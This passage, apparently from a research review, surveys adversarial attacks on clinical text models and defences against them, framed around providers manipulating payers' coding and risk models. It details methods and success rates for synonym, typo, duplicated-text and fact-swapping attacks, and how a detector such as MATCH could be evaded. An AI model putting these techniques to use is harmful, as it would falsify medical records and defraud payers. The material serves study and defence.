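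*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes an early form of this attack, and the 2019 *Science* article cited it in support of its synonym example. For each important word, TextBugger tries five edits: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a letter with a lookalike or one from a neighbouring key, and replacing the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in a table of word meanings. On film reviews averaging 216 words, the black-box version succeeded 100 percent of the time against Amazon's sentiment service by changing 1.2 percent of the words, or two or three per review. Against Google's service, it succeeded 70 percent of the time. Human readers still classified 94.9 percent of the altered texts correctly.

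These results are weak evidence about synonyms, because four of the five kinds of edit are misspellings or stray spaces. In one published example, six edits changed a classifier's rating of a review from negative, with 99.8 percent confidence, to positive, with 81 percent confidence. Five of the six changed spelling or spacing, and the only whole-word replacement turned "no" into "No".

The similarity filter in step 3 has weaknesses that matter more in medicine than in film reviews. Li and colleagues used an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and required the lists for the original and altered texts to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. They found that some tables of word meanings place opposites such as "worst" and "better" close together, because people use them in the same kinds of sentence. A score for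 the whole document also hardly changes when one word in a long note is replaced, even if that word is the diagnosis.

### Two swaps in an invented risk scorer

The opioid example from the *Science* article can show how the steps fit together. Suppose that a payer's model reads a note, adds up the weights of the terms it finds, and converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1:

z = −1.0 + sum of the weights of the terms present

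score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score above 0.5 means high risk. The invented weights are 1.6 for "alcohol abuse", 0.9 for "back pain", 0.4 for "alcohol dependence" and 0.1 for "lumbago".

The original note mentions back pain and alcohol abuse, so z is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. Deleting "alcohol abuse" lowers the score by 0.34, to 0.48, while deleting "back pain" lowers it by 0.17, to 0.65. The attacker therefore starts with "alcohol abuse".

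| Terms in the note | z | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| back pain, alcohol abuse | 1.5 | 0.82 | High risk |
| back pain, alcohol dependence | 0.3 | 0.57 | High risk |
| lumbago, alcohol dependence | −0.5 | 0.38 | Low risk |

Neither swap is enough alone, since replacing only "back pain" leaves the score at 0.67. An attacker who can see scores can tell after the first swap that the search is making progress, but one who sees only "high" or "low" cannot, and may well discard a swap that accounted for more than half the change in score.

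The rarer terms have the smaller weights in this example, and there is a reason why real models can behave in the same way. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which discourages a model from memorising accidents in its data. For a scorer of this kind with a penalty of (λ/2) × weight² on each term, training ends with

size of weight < n / λ

where n is the number of training notes that contain the term. If λ is 10 and "lumbago" occurs in three notes, its weight must stay below 0.3, however risky those three patients were. For "back pain" in 3,000 notes, the limit is 300, which is no limit in practice. Without the penalty, a rare term can get an extreme weight instead, because a handful of unusual patients determine it. So a rare synonym often changes the score, but an attacker has to test which way.

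### Misspelled discharge summaries

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, Raja and Tuwani (2020) tested attacks that used only misspellings. They believed theirs was the first study of adversarial examples in clinical text. They attacked a small convolutional network, a type of model that scans text for short telltale phrases. They had trained it on 8,067 patients' discharge summaries from MIMIC-III to predict which of the 50 most common ICD-9 codes applied.

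The attack was white-box, meaning it required access to the model's internals. It also required the correct codes to measure the model's error. It used the gradient to find the word with the most influence on that error, generated every possible typo of four kinds (an added, missing, swapped or mistyped letter), and kept the one that increased the error most. It then repeated this on other words, making up to 30 typos in a summary of about 1,400 words.

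Raja and Tuwani measured top-5 precision, the share of the model's five highest-scoring codes that the hospital had assigned. They ran the attack on 1,725 summaries, then repeated it with randomly chosen words.

| Choice of words | No typos | 10 typos | 20 typos | 30 typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.62 | 0.592 | 0.574 | 0.567 |
| By gradient | 0.62 | 0.549 | 0.462 | 0.377 |

Before the attack, about three of the model's top five codes were right. Thirty deliberately placed typos reduced that to fewer than two, while thirty randomly placed typos made little difference. The random test still used the most damaging typo for each word, so ordinary typing errors would probably do even less harm.

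Raja and Tuwani's data preparation helps explain the damage. They replaced every word that occurred fewer than three times in the training summaries with a single placeholder for unknown words. When the attack changed "tracheostomy" to "tacheostomy", a typo that would not confuse a doctor, the model almost certainly received the placeholder and lost the evidence of a breathing tube.

Ten typos lowered coding precision on one patient's summary from 0.8 to 0.2. On another summary, ten typos raised it from 0.2 to 0.8, because the algorithm that added the typos had no rule against keeping ones that improved the coding. These results suggest that the model's output depends on a few words, and that changing them can make the coding better or worse.

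The misspellings mostly preserve the meaning for a human reader, but Raja and Tuwani didn't test this with readers. At least one edit went beyond a typo, turning "tube feeds" into "ttube fees". The attack is also of limited use to a provider, because thirty misspelled medical terms in one summary would look odd to an auditor and a dictionary of clinical words would correct many of them, though Raja and Tuwani expected this fix to be incomplete.

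### Synonyms from medical dictionaries

General-purpose synonym attacks handle medical terms badly because many of these terms are phrases, such as "colorectal adenoma", and replacing one word of a phrase usually produces nonsense. *BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) dealt with this by marking the names of drugs and diseases, then looking up synonyms for the whole name in DrugBank, a drug database, and MeSH, the US National Library of Medicine's list of medical subject headings. For ordinary words, the attack blanked out the word and used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to generate ten replacements that would fit. It discarded replacements that were the wrong part of speech or had a similarity below 0.75. If no synonym worked, the attack tried misspellings and then wrote out numbers as words.

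The six target models had to decide whether a text mentioned a harmful effect of a drug. The texts came from two collections, one of sentences from medical literature and one of tweets, so neither contained patient notes. The attack was black-box but used the probability the model gave each answer. The table shows the share of texts each model classified correctly.

| Model | Sentences, before | Sentences, after | Tweets, before | Tweets, after |
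|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical attention network | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| BERT | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| SciBERT | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.46 |

Assuming that the texts a model already got wrong stayed wrong, the attack success rate on the sentences was about 48 percent for BioBERT and 19 percent for RoBERTa. Training on medical text gave no protection. BioBERT and SciBERT, which were trained on large amounts of scientific text, lost more accuracy than ordinary BERT, and ClinicalBERT lost about as much. RoBERTa, a general model trained for longer and on more text than BERT, lost the least, and the attack had to change 23 percent of the words in a sentence to cause that loss.

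The figures in the table combine all the types of edit, so they overstate the effect of synonyms alone. When Mondal tested the edits separately on two of the models, synonyms lowered accuracy by about 35 points, and scrambling letters lowered it by about 38. The synonym effect is still large, and it is more relevant to a provider because synonyms pass a spelling check.

To check whether the altered texts kept their meaning, Mondal also had two biomedical experts read 100 from each collection and decide whether each one mentioned a harmful drug effect. Their answers matched the original label for 90 percent of the sentences and 94 percent of the tweets. The changes may therefore have altered the correct answer for up to a tenth of the sentences, and those should not count as successful attacks. The experts rated the sentences 4.56 out of 5 for naturalness, against 3.55 for TextFooler, a general-purpose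 attack.

The experts were also judging a question whose answer was easy to preserve. In one sentence, the attack replaced "pulmonary eosinophilia" with "Loeffler syndrome", a short-lived form of the same lung condition. The swap doesn't change the answer to the question about side effects, but in a patient's note the new term would make a narrower claim about the illness. Another swap changed "schizophrenia" to "dementia praecox", a name psychiatrists gave up a century ago. The meaning is the same, but the old term would surprise anyone who read the chart.

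Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, left the medical terms unchanged and altered the words around them. They targeted entity recognition, in which a model marks the words that name a disease or a chemical. Software that assigns codes may begin with this step, and a condition it misses may never get a code. They tested about 1,000 sentences, containing some 2,100 names, from two biomedical research collections.

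Their attack followed the greedy steps closely. It allowed up to 50 synonyms for each word, each with the same part of speech and a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original, and required a sentence similarity of at least 0.8. Earlier attacks had set no minimum for word similarity, which could allow unrelated pairs such as "cat" and "dustpan". In the collection of disease names, the attack made BERT, BioBERT and SciBERT miss between 20 and 26 percent of the names they had first marked correctly. In the collection with both diseases and chemicals, the models missed or mislabelled between 38 and 45 percent, and got a further 29 to 53 percent partly wrong. Changing one word was often enough. That word was usually next to the name or one further away, and was often a verb.

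Dirkson and colleagues also tested the attack without the ranking in step 1. On a collection of news text, it fooled BERT completely on 9.5 percent of names, compared with 37.3 percent when the ranking was used. Raja and Tuwani had found the same pattern with random typos in a different task. Models of this period coped fairly well with careless variation in wording but poorly with changes chosen by querying the model.

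Many of the successful synonyms were rare words, such as "salubrious" for "healthy", which fits the argument about rare terms and small weights. Others were not synonyms, such as "sterling" for "pound" in "10 mg/pound" and "implication" for "influence" in "both drugs influence". Four linguists, whom Dirkson and colleagues describe as volunteer PhD students from their own laboratory, rated the sentences for grammar. Two of them rated the biomedical sentences. One's average fell from 4.43 to 3.86 out of 5 and the other's from 4.78 to 4.35, and they agreed only slightly. No one with medical training checked whether the sentences still meant the same thing.

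### Copied text

Repeating part of a record adds no new statement, so it avoids the problem of finding a true synonym. Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022), in *“Note Bloat” impacts deep learning-based NLP models for clinical prediction tasks*, studied the copied text in electronic records, where doctors often paste in an earlier note and edit it. They used two methods to remove the repeated text for four prediction tasks on a public database of hospital records. The models usually did no worse without it, and sometimes did significantly better. The researchers then added duplicate notes to records that trained models had classified correctly, and some of the predictions became wrong.

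The invented risk scorer shows one way this could happen. Suppose it counts every occurrence of a term. The reworded note, with "lumbago" and "alcohol dependence", scored 0.38. Three copies of the same note give z = −1.0 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5 and a score of 0.62, so the patient moves from low risk to high. Another possible cause is a length limit. Many models of the time read only the first few hundred words of a record, and a long copied passage near the start would push later facts past the limit.

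The attack showed that such errors were possible, but it is hard to conclude more without knowing how often duplicates changed a prediction. The attack is of practical interest because an investigator would struggle to tell a deliberate duplicate from a doctor's habit of repeating text. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, a study of one academic medical centre, found that notes grew 60 percent longer between 2009 and 2018. By 2018, in 38 of 46 specialties, more than half of the typical note was identical to the patient's previous one. A payer could counter the attack simply by removing repeated text before the model reads it. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for large language models, partly to save money.

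### Attacks that changed the facts

Several experiments replaced one medical fact with another. In a second attack, Dirkson and colleagues swapped each disease or chemical for a different one of the same type, chosen from 50 random candidates. The attack succeeded on more than 99 percent of the biomedical names. This is a fair test of entity recognition, because the model should still mark the new name as a disease or chemical. The replacements that worked were usually rarer in the training data than the originals, which suggests that the models had largely memorised names and made little use of the surrounding sentence. But the same swap in a patient's note would make the note false, and a coding model that changed its code in response would be working correctly.

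Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, applied a similar idea to multiple-choice medical exams. They left the patient's story and the correct answer untouched and replaced one of the wrong answers with another drug or disease name. The names came from lists of about 2,300 approved drugs and 9,800 diseases. To choose among so many with few queries, the attack drew names at random with a probability that depended on distance from the correct answer:

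probability of name e = h(k, e)^n / sum of h(k, e′)^n over all names e′

Here k is the correct answer and h is the distance in meaning between two names, as measured by an encoder. A negative n favours names close to the correct answer, and a positive n favours distant ones.

Both settings worked better than choosing uniformly at random for most models. Close names seem to work because the model confuses them with the right answer. Distant ones were often obscure, such as technetium Tc 99m exametazime, a tracer for medical scans, and the same few caused errors on many different questions. The attack changed 10 to 32 percent of correct answers with one attempt per question and the better of the two settings, depending on the model and the exam. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, was among the less vulnerable models, at 11 to 12 percent.

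Allowing eight attempts raised the rate as high as 62 percent, but that figure comes from Flan-T5-xl, which had answered only 26 percent of those questions correctly. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so many of its correct answers must have been luck, and almost any change can undo a lucky guess. A medical version of Llama 3 is a better test because it got 77 percent of the disease questions right. Replacing one disease name changed 18.5 percent of its correct answers, about twice the rate for a replacement chosen uniformly at random.

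In some cases, it is doubtful that the correct answer stayed the same. The study's main example describes a woman who takes the antidepressant phenelzine and develops a severe headache at a wine tasting. The question asks what is most likely to be raised, and the answer is blood pressure. The model got this wrong after the attack replaced the answer option "creatine phosphokinase" with "parathyroid hormone". But the woman also has a significant vitamin D deficiency, which commonly raises parathyroid hormone. Blood pressure is still the best answer, but the attack replaced a poor alternative with a reasonable one. Xian and colleagues measured the change in meaning with an encoder, which rated the original and altered questions as nearly identical because only one short phrase in a long text had changed.

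*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) attacked survival models through the codes in a patient's history instead of text. These models predict how long it will be before a patient has a particular event, in this case acute kidney injury. A hospital might use such a model to decide who needs attention first. The data covered more than 77,000 patients at a university medical centre, with an average of 66 diagnosis and drug codes each.

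The attack was greedy and black-box, and at each step it could add, remove or replace a code. It ranked the possible changes by

effect on the predicted time × e^(a × similarity to the original record)

where a is a constant that sets how much similarity counts. New codes had to come from the same branch of the classification as an existing code and usually occur alongside it. An encoder had to rate the altered history at least 0.90 similar to the original.

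The measure of damage was the concordance index, the share of patient pairs that the model puts in the right order, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The attack altered the records of 3,549 test patients, and the index fell as follows.

| Survival model | Before | After random changes | After SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
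| DeepSurv | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| N-MTLR | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| DeepHit | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Values this far below 0.5 mean that the attack almost reversed the order, putting the least urgent patients first. To do this, it altered every patient's record and used the true outcomes, as well as the model's predictions, to decide which predictions to raise and which to lower. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might learn from an early medical opinion which patients are urgent, but no one would know the exact order of several thousand patients.

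The changes were also larger than the similarity scores suggest. For one patient with 44 codes, the attack removed two, replaced four and added five, which brought the predicted kidney injury 28 percent closer. The encoder rated the two histories 0.96 similar. One replacement swapped a barbiturate for a benzodiazepine, a different kind of sedative. Heart attack was the diagnosis the attack added most often, in about one case in eight. Adding it to the record of someone who has not had one makes the record false, even if the encoder gives a high similarity score. The study relied on the classification, the co-occurrence rule and the encoder to keep the records plausible, and reports no review by clinicians.

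### Payment as a target

None of these attacks was designed to raise a payment or win an approval. SurvAttack came closest to affecting billing, though unintentionally, because a heart attack code can count as a major complication on a hospital claim. Adding a false code for that purpose would be ordinary upcoding, and the attacker would gain from it even if no survival model existed.

Raja and Tuwani attacked a coding model directly, but their attack was untargeted. In the summary with the misspelled "tracheostomy", mechanical ventilation dropped out of the model's top five codes and two kinds of anaemia entered. Ventilation can raise the payment for a stay, so a hospital that relied on this model could have lost money from such an error. A targeted attack would have to judge each edit by the payment the predicted codes would produce. The search would probably be harder, because a grouper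 often assigns the same payment group after a code changes.

The most valuable codes may also lie outside the 50 common ones in the test. Raja and Tuwani left out rarer codes partly because they thought attacking them would be trivial. A model learns a rare code from a few examples and tends to rely on a few keywords, which an attacker can add or remove. Adding a keyword for a condition the patient doesn't have again makes the note false. None of these studies ran the more revealing test, which would have compared several true ways of describing a condition the patient did have.

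Most of the attackers also had far more access to the model than a provider has to a payer's system. Mondal's attack and the one on entity recognition needed a new score after every trial word. SurvAttack needed a new predicted time after every trial code, and took about 18 seconds of computing per patient. Xian and colleagues saw only the model's chosen answer and had a strict limit on attempts, which is closer to a doctor's office dealing with an insurer. But eight attempts at an exam question take almost no time, while eight differently worded requests for the same patient's scan could take weeks and would leave the payer with eight versions of the record to compare.

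## 2020 to 2026: defences tried on clinical text models

To make models of medical text less prone to error, researchers trained them on altered text, compared notes with the patient's measurements, deleted words that a model relied on too heavily, and hid the names of diseases and drugs during training. Another technique replaces each medical term with a standard concept before the model processes it, so the choice of synonym should not affect the output. These defences reduced accuracy, took more computing time or raised more false alarms, and few researchers tested them against attackers who adapt to them.

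### Training on altered text

Adversarial training adds altered texts, with their correct answers, to the material a model learns from. In its full form, it is a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over x′ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a training text, y is its correct answer, S(x) is the set of rewordings the attacker may use, and L is the size of the model's error. The inner search finds the rewording that causes the largest error, and the outer search adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The worst rewording changes whenever the weights do, so the attack should run again throughout training, which is very slow for text.

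In *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) used a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. They ran attacks on the training texts, mixed the results with the originals and trained each model on the mixture. Their four attack methods included TextBugger and TextFooler, both forms of the greedy substitution attack. The target models were BioBERT, SciBERT, BioMed-RoBERTa (RoBERTa with extra training on 2.7 million scientific papers) and Bio-ClinicalBERT (BioBERT with extra training on notes from MIMIC-III). The five tasks included judging whether one medical sentence follows from another and classifying sentences in research abstracts. Two of the tasks used clinical text, but none involved billing codes or coverage.

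The table gives average scores out of 100 across the five tasks. The last two columns are for models trained on both misspellings and word swaps.

| Model | Clean text, before | Attacked text, before | Clean text, after | Attacked text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 87.4 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 81.5 |
| SciBERT | 87.1 | 67.1 | 90.4 | 79.9 |
| BioMed-RoBERTa | 88.9 | 68.4 | 92.0 | 82.1 |
| Bio-ClinicalBERT | 87.6 | 68.0 | 91.4 | 80.2 |

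The attacks lowered the models' scores by about 20 points before adversarial training and about 10 points after it. Scores on clean text rose by three to four points, probably because the altered texts served as extra training data. *RanAT4BIE* (2025), a study of biomedical information extraction, notes the contrast with image recognition, where adversarial training made models more robust but worse at ordinary inputs. For text, the main drawback is the work of generating the examples, since the attacker has to query the model for every trial word.

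The method assumes that every rewording in S(x) has the same correct answer as the original, but one of Moradi and Samwald's own examples casts doubt on this. In the original pair of sentences, the first described a heart tracing and the second concluded that the patient had "an acute STEMI", a type of heart attack. When "acute" was changed to "severe", BioBERT no longer classified the second sentence as following from the first, and Moradi and Samwald counted this as an error. But "acute" describes a sudden onset, while "severe" describes how bad the condition is, which the tracing may not show. BioBERT's classification was therefore defensible, and training on the reworded pair with the original label would teach a model to draw a conclusion that the text does not support.

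Moradi and Samwald also do not say whether they ran the attacks again on the retrained models or reused the old altered texts, which can make a large difference to the results. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, tested both ways on a model that sorted news articles by subject. Under one synonym attack, the ordinary model got 37.5 percent of the articles right. After adversarial training, it got 86.5 percent of the same altered articles right, but only 52 percent when the attack searched for new rewordings against the retrained model. If Moradi and Samwald reused their texts, the gains they report are probably too high.

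*ACE-ICD* (2025) applies a related method to diagnosis coding. It uses a large language model to spell out the acronyms in a note, then trains the coding model to give the same predictions for both versions. This made coding more accurate, but the published results do not cover attacks. The method also depends on the language model expanding each acronym correctly. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a heart valve disease, and a wrong expansion would train the coding model to treat the two as equivalent.

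### Checking the note against the measurements

An attacker who rewords a discharge summary leaves the heart rates, blood pressures and laboratory results in the hospital record unchanged. Wang, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries*, built a detector called MATCH that checks whether the summary is consistent with these measurements. They tested it on MIMIC-III, where a version of ClinicalBERT read discharge summaries and predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

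MATCH works in three steps.

1. ClinicalBERT turns the discharge summary into a list of numbers. A second network does the same for 90 vital signs and laboratory values from the last 120 hours of the stay.
2. Two small networks convert these lists into a common form. They learn from unaltered records, where the text and the measurements should agree, to make the two lists as similar as possible.
3. The system flags a record if the distance between the converted lists is above a threshold δ:

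‖p₁(F₁(note)) − p₂(F₂(measurements))‖ > δ

The models F₁ and F₂ produce the lists, and the networks p₁ and p₂ convert them. A lower threshold catches more altered notes but also flags more unaltered ones.

An attack that changes ClinicalBERT's prediction usually also changes the list of numbers the model produces for the note, which moves the note away from the measurements. Because MATCH does not compare individual facts, it can catch a synonym that misleads the model even if the note's meaning stays the same.

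Wang, Park and colleagues tried one attack that misspells words and another, the white-box Text-FGM, that replaces words with near neighbours. A spelling checker combined with MATCH caught almost all the misspelled notes with almost no false alarms. The checker was little use against Text-FGM, because replacing whole words left the notes with about as many misspellings as unaltered ones. To compare MATCH with adversarial training, the team reversed the prediction on every note that MATCH flagged. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions under Text-FGM. On clean notes, the model got 67.2 percent right.

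| Share of words the attack could change | No defence | Adversarial training | MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 48.3 | 47.1 | 52.2 |
| 8% | 45.0 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| 16% | 40.7 | 43.5 | 52.5 |

MATCH did better than adversarial training, which barely helped on these long summaries, but random guessing would get 50 percent of the predictions right. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the study's reported success rate of almost 80 percent for Text-FGM when it could change 8 percent of the words. That rate would leave about 13 percent of predictions correct, so the test may have mixed altered and unaltered notes.

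False alarms are the main drawback. Wang, Park and colleagues report that when 16 percent of the words could be changed, MATCH caught more than 60 percent of the notes altered by Text-FGM and wrongly flagged about 20 percent of the clean ones. At those rates, if a payer received 10,000 notes and 100 had been altered, MATCH would flag about 60 altered notes and 1,980 clean ones. A reviewer would have to read about 34 flagged notes to find each altered one.

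Some rewordings would be very hard for MATCH to catch, because the measurements fit both versions of the note. If a patient really has sepsis, her fever and fast heartbeat are consistent with both "urosepsis" and "sepsis due to urinary tract infection". Other changes concern facts that the measurements don't reflect, such as how long a patient has had back pain or whether six weeks of physiotherapy failed. These facts often decide a request for prior authorization. MATCH is better suited to catching a false statement that conflicts with the measurements, such as a diagnosis of sepsis in a patient whose vital signs and blood tests were normal throughout. Unlike a hash of the note, it could catch such a statement even if the doctor wrote it in the first draft.

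The payer would need the measurements to run the check, and a hospital normally sends only a claim. The method also assumes that the measurements are genuine. Both attacks in the study targeted ClinicalBERT alone, so neither tried to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector and had access to its internals could measure the distance for each trial rewording and keep only the rewordings with distances below δ.

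### Deleting the words that give the answer away

Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, studied a convolutional network that classified pathology reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection, into 25 cancer types. The network had learned to rely heavily on the names of the types, such as "breast" and "sarcoma", which often appeared in the reports. An attacker could therefore guess which words mattered without any access to the model.

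The simplest attack added a class name to every report, whatever cancer the patient had. Other attacks misspelled some of the names or replaced them all with a single name. The defence was to remove all 25 names from the reports and train a new model on the remaining text. The table shows the percentage of the 1,272 test reports that each model classified correctly.

| Attack | Original model | Model trained without the names |
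|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| "Breast" added three times at the end | 23.4 | 95.4 |
| "Breast" added three times at random places | 71.9 | 95.4 |
| "Sarcoma" added three times at the end | 75.9 | 95.4 |
| Three class names misspelled | 92.3 | 95.8 |
| All class names replaced with "breast" | 37.7 | 95.8 |

Copies of a word reduced accuracy more when they were side by side than when they were scattered. The network matched patterns against windows of three, four and five words and kept only the strongest match for each pattern. Five adjacent copies of "breast" filled the widest window and reduced accuracy to 14.9 percent, and twenty copies did not reduce it further.

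The defence lowered accuracy on clean reports by less than one percentage point, because other words in a pathology report also identify the cancer. It blocked the attacks almost by definition, since they used exactly the words it had removed. Fatehi and colleagues did not test other words. An attacker who knew about the filter could try "mammary" or the name of a typical breast tumour, which the new model may depend on more now that it can't use "breast".

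Adding "breast" to a report on a kidney tumour also makes the report nonsensical or false, so the attack is not a subtle rewording. The filter would also suit few billing tasks, because a model that assigns diagnosis codes needs to read the names of diagnoses. Deleting "sepsis" from every note, for example, would remove the best evidence for the sepsis code. Fatehi and colleagues do make a good case against adversarial training here. They argue that a model already biased towards certain words would become more biased if it saw extra examples containing them.

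### Hiding diseases and drugs during training

Masking is a milder form of filtering that replaces a term with a marker for its type. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) tested it on a model that labels research articles by type, such as randomised trial, cohort study or case report. The texts were the titles, abstracts and indexing details of 166,192 articles, not patient notes. The team chose this task because a study's design should not depend on the disease it covers, yet the model used disease and drug names to classify articles.

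Researchers replaced the names of diseases, drugs, genes, body parts, places and bodily processes in half of the training articles with markers such as "disorder" or "chemical". They also tried domain-adversarial training, which is different from adversarial training. It adds a second classifier to predict the article's subject from the model's internal numbers. Training then adjusts those numbers to make the second classifier fail, so that they contain less information about the subject.

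In the hardest test, Ming and colleagues replaced every recognised term with a different one of the same type and also deleted, inserted or swapped some words at random. The table gives the attack success rate and the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. A perfect F1 score is 1.

| Training | Attack success | F1, clean text | F1, altered text | Training time |
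|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.4% | 0.668 | 0.573 | 11.25 hours |
| Masking | 20.6% | 0.668 | 0.601 | 11.25 hours |
| Domain-adversarial | 25.3% | 0.671 | 0.576 | 19.8 hours |
| Both | 19.9% | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.8 hours |

The combined method had the lowest attack success rate, but masking alone achieved most of the reduction and took no extra training time. Adding the second classifier lowered the rate by only another 0.6 points and made training take 76 percent longer. The attack success rate here counts correct labels the model lost but not wrong labels it gained. Wrong labels would matter more in billing because a hospital can be paid for a code that doesn't apply to its patient.

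Ming and colleagues also distinguished synonyms from changes of concept, which many earlier studies had mixed. For example, "large intestine cancer" is a synonym for "colorectal cancer", while replacing it with a type of bladder cancer changes the concept. Changes of concept harmed every model more than synonyms did. When the team replaced only 30 percent of the terms with synonyms, the defended models did little better than the ordinary one.

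The method sometimes hid useful information. One article described a randomised trial in pigs, which the ordinary model correctly labelled as a veterinary trial. The combined model missed the label because it had been trained to give less weight to words about animals. Masking every training article instead of half lowered the scores on clean and altered text. The risk of hiding useful information would be much greater in diagnosis coding, where the model has to identify the disease. Masking makes more sense for details that should not influence a decision, such as the hospital's name.

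### One concept for every synonym

In concept normalization, software replaces each medical term in a note with an identifier from a standard vocabulary before the model reads the note. The usual vocabulary is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which gives synonyms the same identifier. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) describes a system that uses this step to merge different mentions of the same problem, treatment or test.

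Write g(x) for the list of concepts that the software finds in note x, and h for a model that sees only this list. The output is then h(g(x)), and

if g(x′) = g(x), then h(g(x′)) = h(g(x))

If "hypertension" and "high blood pressure" have the same identifier, replacing one with the other cannot change the model's output, however badly the model was trained. The defence works against any rewording that preserves meaning, provided the software maps both versions of the note to the same concepts.

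Mapping terms to concepts cannot remove code-changing rewordings, because those terms stand for different concepts. In the invented risk scorer, replacing "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence" lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57. A scorer that used concepts would still have a separate weight for each diagnosis, so the swap would still lower the score. A designer could merge the two concepts, but a coding model would then have no basis for choosing between the two codes. "Urosepsis" and "sepsis due to urinary tract infection" have to stay separate for the same reason. A payer could use a coarser set of concepts for coverage decisions than for coding, but someone would have to decide which distinctions are irrelevant to each treatment.

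Mapping terms to concepts is also difficult. In *Impact of translation on biomedical information extraction from real-life clinical notes* (Gérardin, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), the better of two methods chose the right UMLS concept 74 percent of the time when given terms that people had already marked in English notes. The rate for French notes was 57 percent. Results look better under a looser standard. In *Exploring the Consistency, Quality and Challenges in Manual and Automated Coding* (2023), a study of diagnoses in hospital outpatient letters, 88 percent of automated codes and 98 percent of human codes were good or acceptable matches for the main clinical meaning.

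General-purpose large language models have not solved the problem. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on assigning codes from SNOMED CT, another standard vocabulary, to terms in discharge summaries. Even with the terms already marked, the models chose the right code only 30 to 45 percent of the time, and 14 to 19 percent of their codes did not exist in the edition the team used. When the models had to choose from a list of five candidates, nonexistent codes almost disappeared, but the models found only about a quarter of the concepts in the notes. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing product, and they used that product to help label the test data. Newer models have since replaced the three they tested.

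These studies measured whether the software chose the correct concept, but a defence against rewording mainly needs it to choose the same concept for terms that mean the same thing. If the software maps both "hypertension" and "high blood pressure" to the same wrong concept, swapping one for the other still has no effect, although the output may be wrong for both. An attacker could also target the mapping software. Dirkson and colleagues had already made models miss the name of a disease by changing a word next to it, and a concept that the software misses never reaches the scorer.

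### Attackers who know the defence

None of the four studies that tested defences on biomedical text reports an attack designed to get around the defence. Moradi and Samwald do not make clear whether they attacked the retrained models. The attacks in the MATCH study did not take the detector into account, Fatehi and colleagues reused their original attack words, and Ming and colleagues used substitutions that did not depend on the model's answers. An attacker who can study the defended system could therefore succeed more often than these studies report.

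Wang, Jin and colleagues developed a defence for general text that resembles concept normalization but finds the synonyms automatically. Their software groups words with similar meanings and replaces each with a common word from its group. On film reviews, the defence reduced BERT's accuracy on clean text from 92.3 to 89.5 percent. The team also reran the attacks on the defended model, and accuracy under one synonym attack rose from 40.7 to 89.3 percent. However, the attacker and the defender took their synonyms from the same source, so an attacker with a different thesaurus might find pairs that the software had not grouped.

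Certified defences aim for a mathematical guarantee that no combination of listed synonyms can change the model's output. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, but it covers only attacks that use those synonyms. One such method in Wang, Jin and colleagues' comparison reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered film reviews from 88.7 to 78.6 percent, and they considered it impractical for models as large as BERT. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) describes a newer attempt at such a guarantee.

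For clinical notes, any such guarantee depends on the list of synonyms. If the list left out "high blood pressure" as a synonym for "hypertension", an attacker could still use that swap. If it listed "acute" and "severe" as synonyms, the model would have to ignore a real clinical difference to meet the guarantee. Most of these defences also require retraining the model or access to its internal numbers. A payer that uses a large language model through an outside company may be unable to do either, and may be limited to changing the prompt.

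## 2024 to 2026: large language models that change their answer with the wording

The small models in the earlier attacks each did one job, such as predicting readmission, and learned it from thousands of labelled examples. A general large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, doesn't need this training. A hospital or payer gives it a whole note with written instructions, such as to decide whether the patient needs a scan, and the model replies in words. Outside researchers usually can't see such a model's gradients and often can't see a confidence score. Since 2024, most have therefore tested robustness more simply, by editing a note, giving the model both versions with the same instructions, and comparing the answers.

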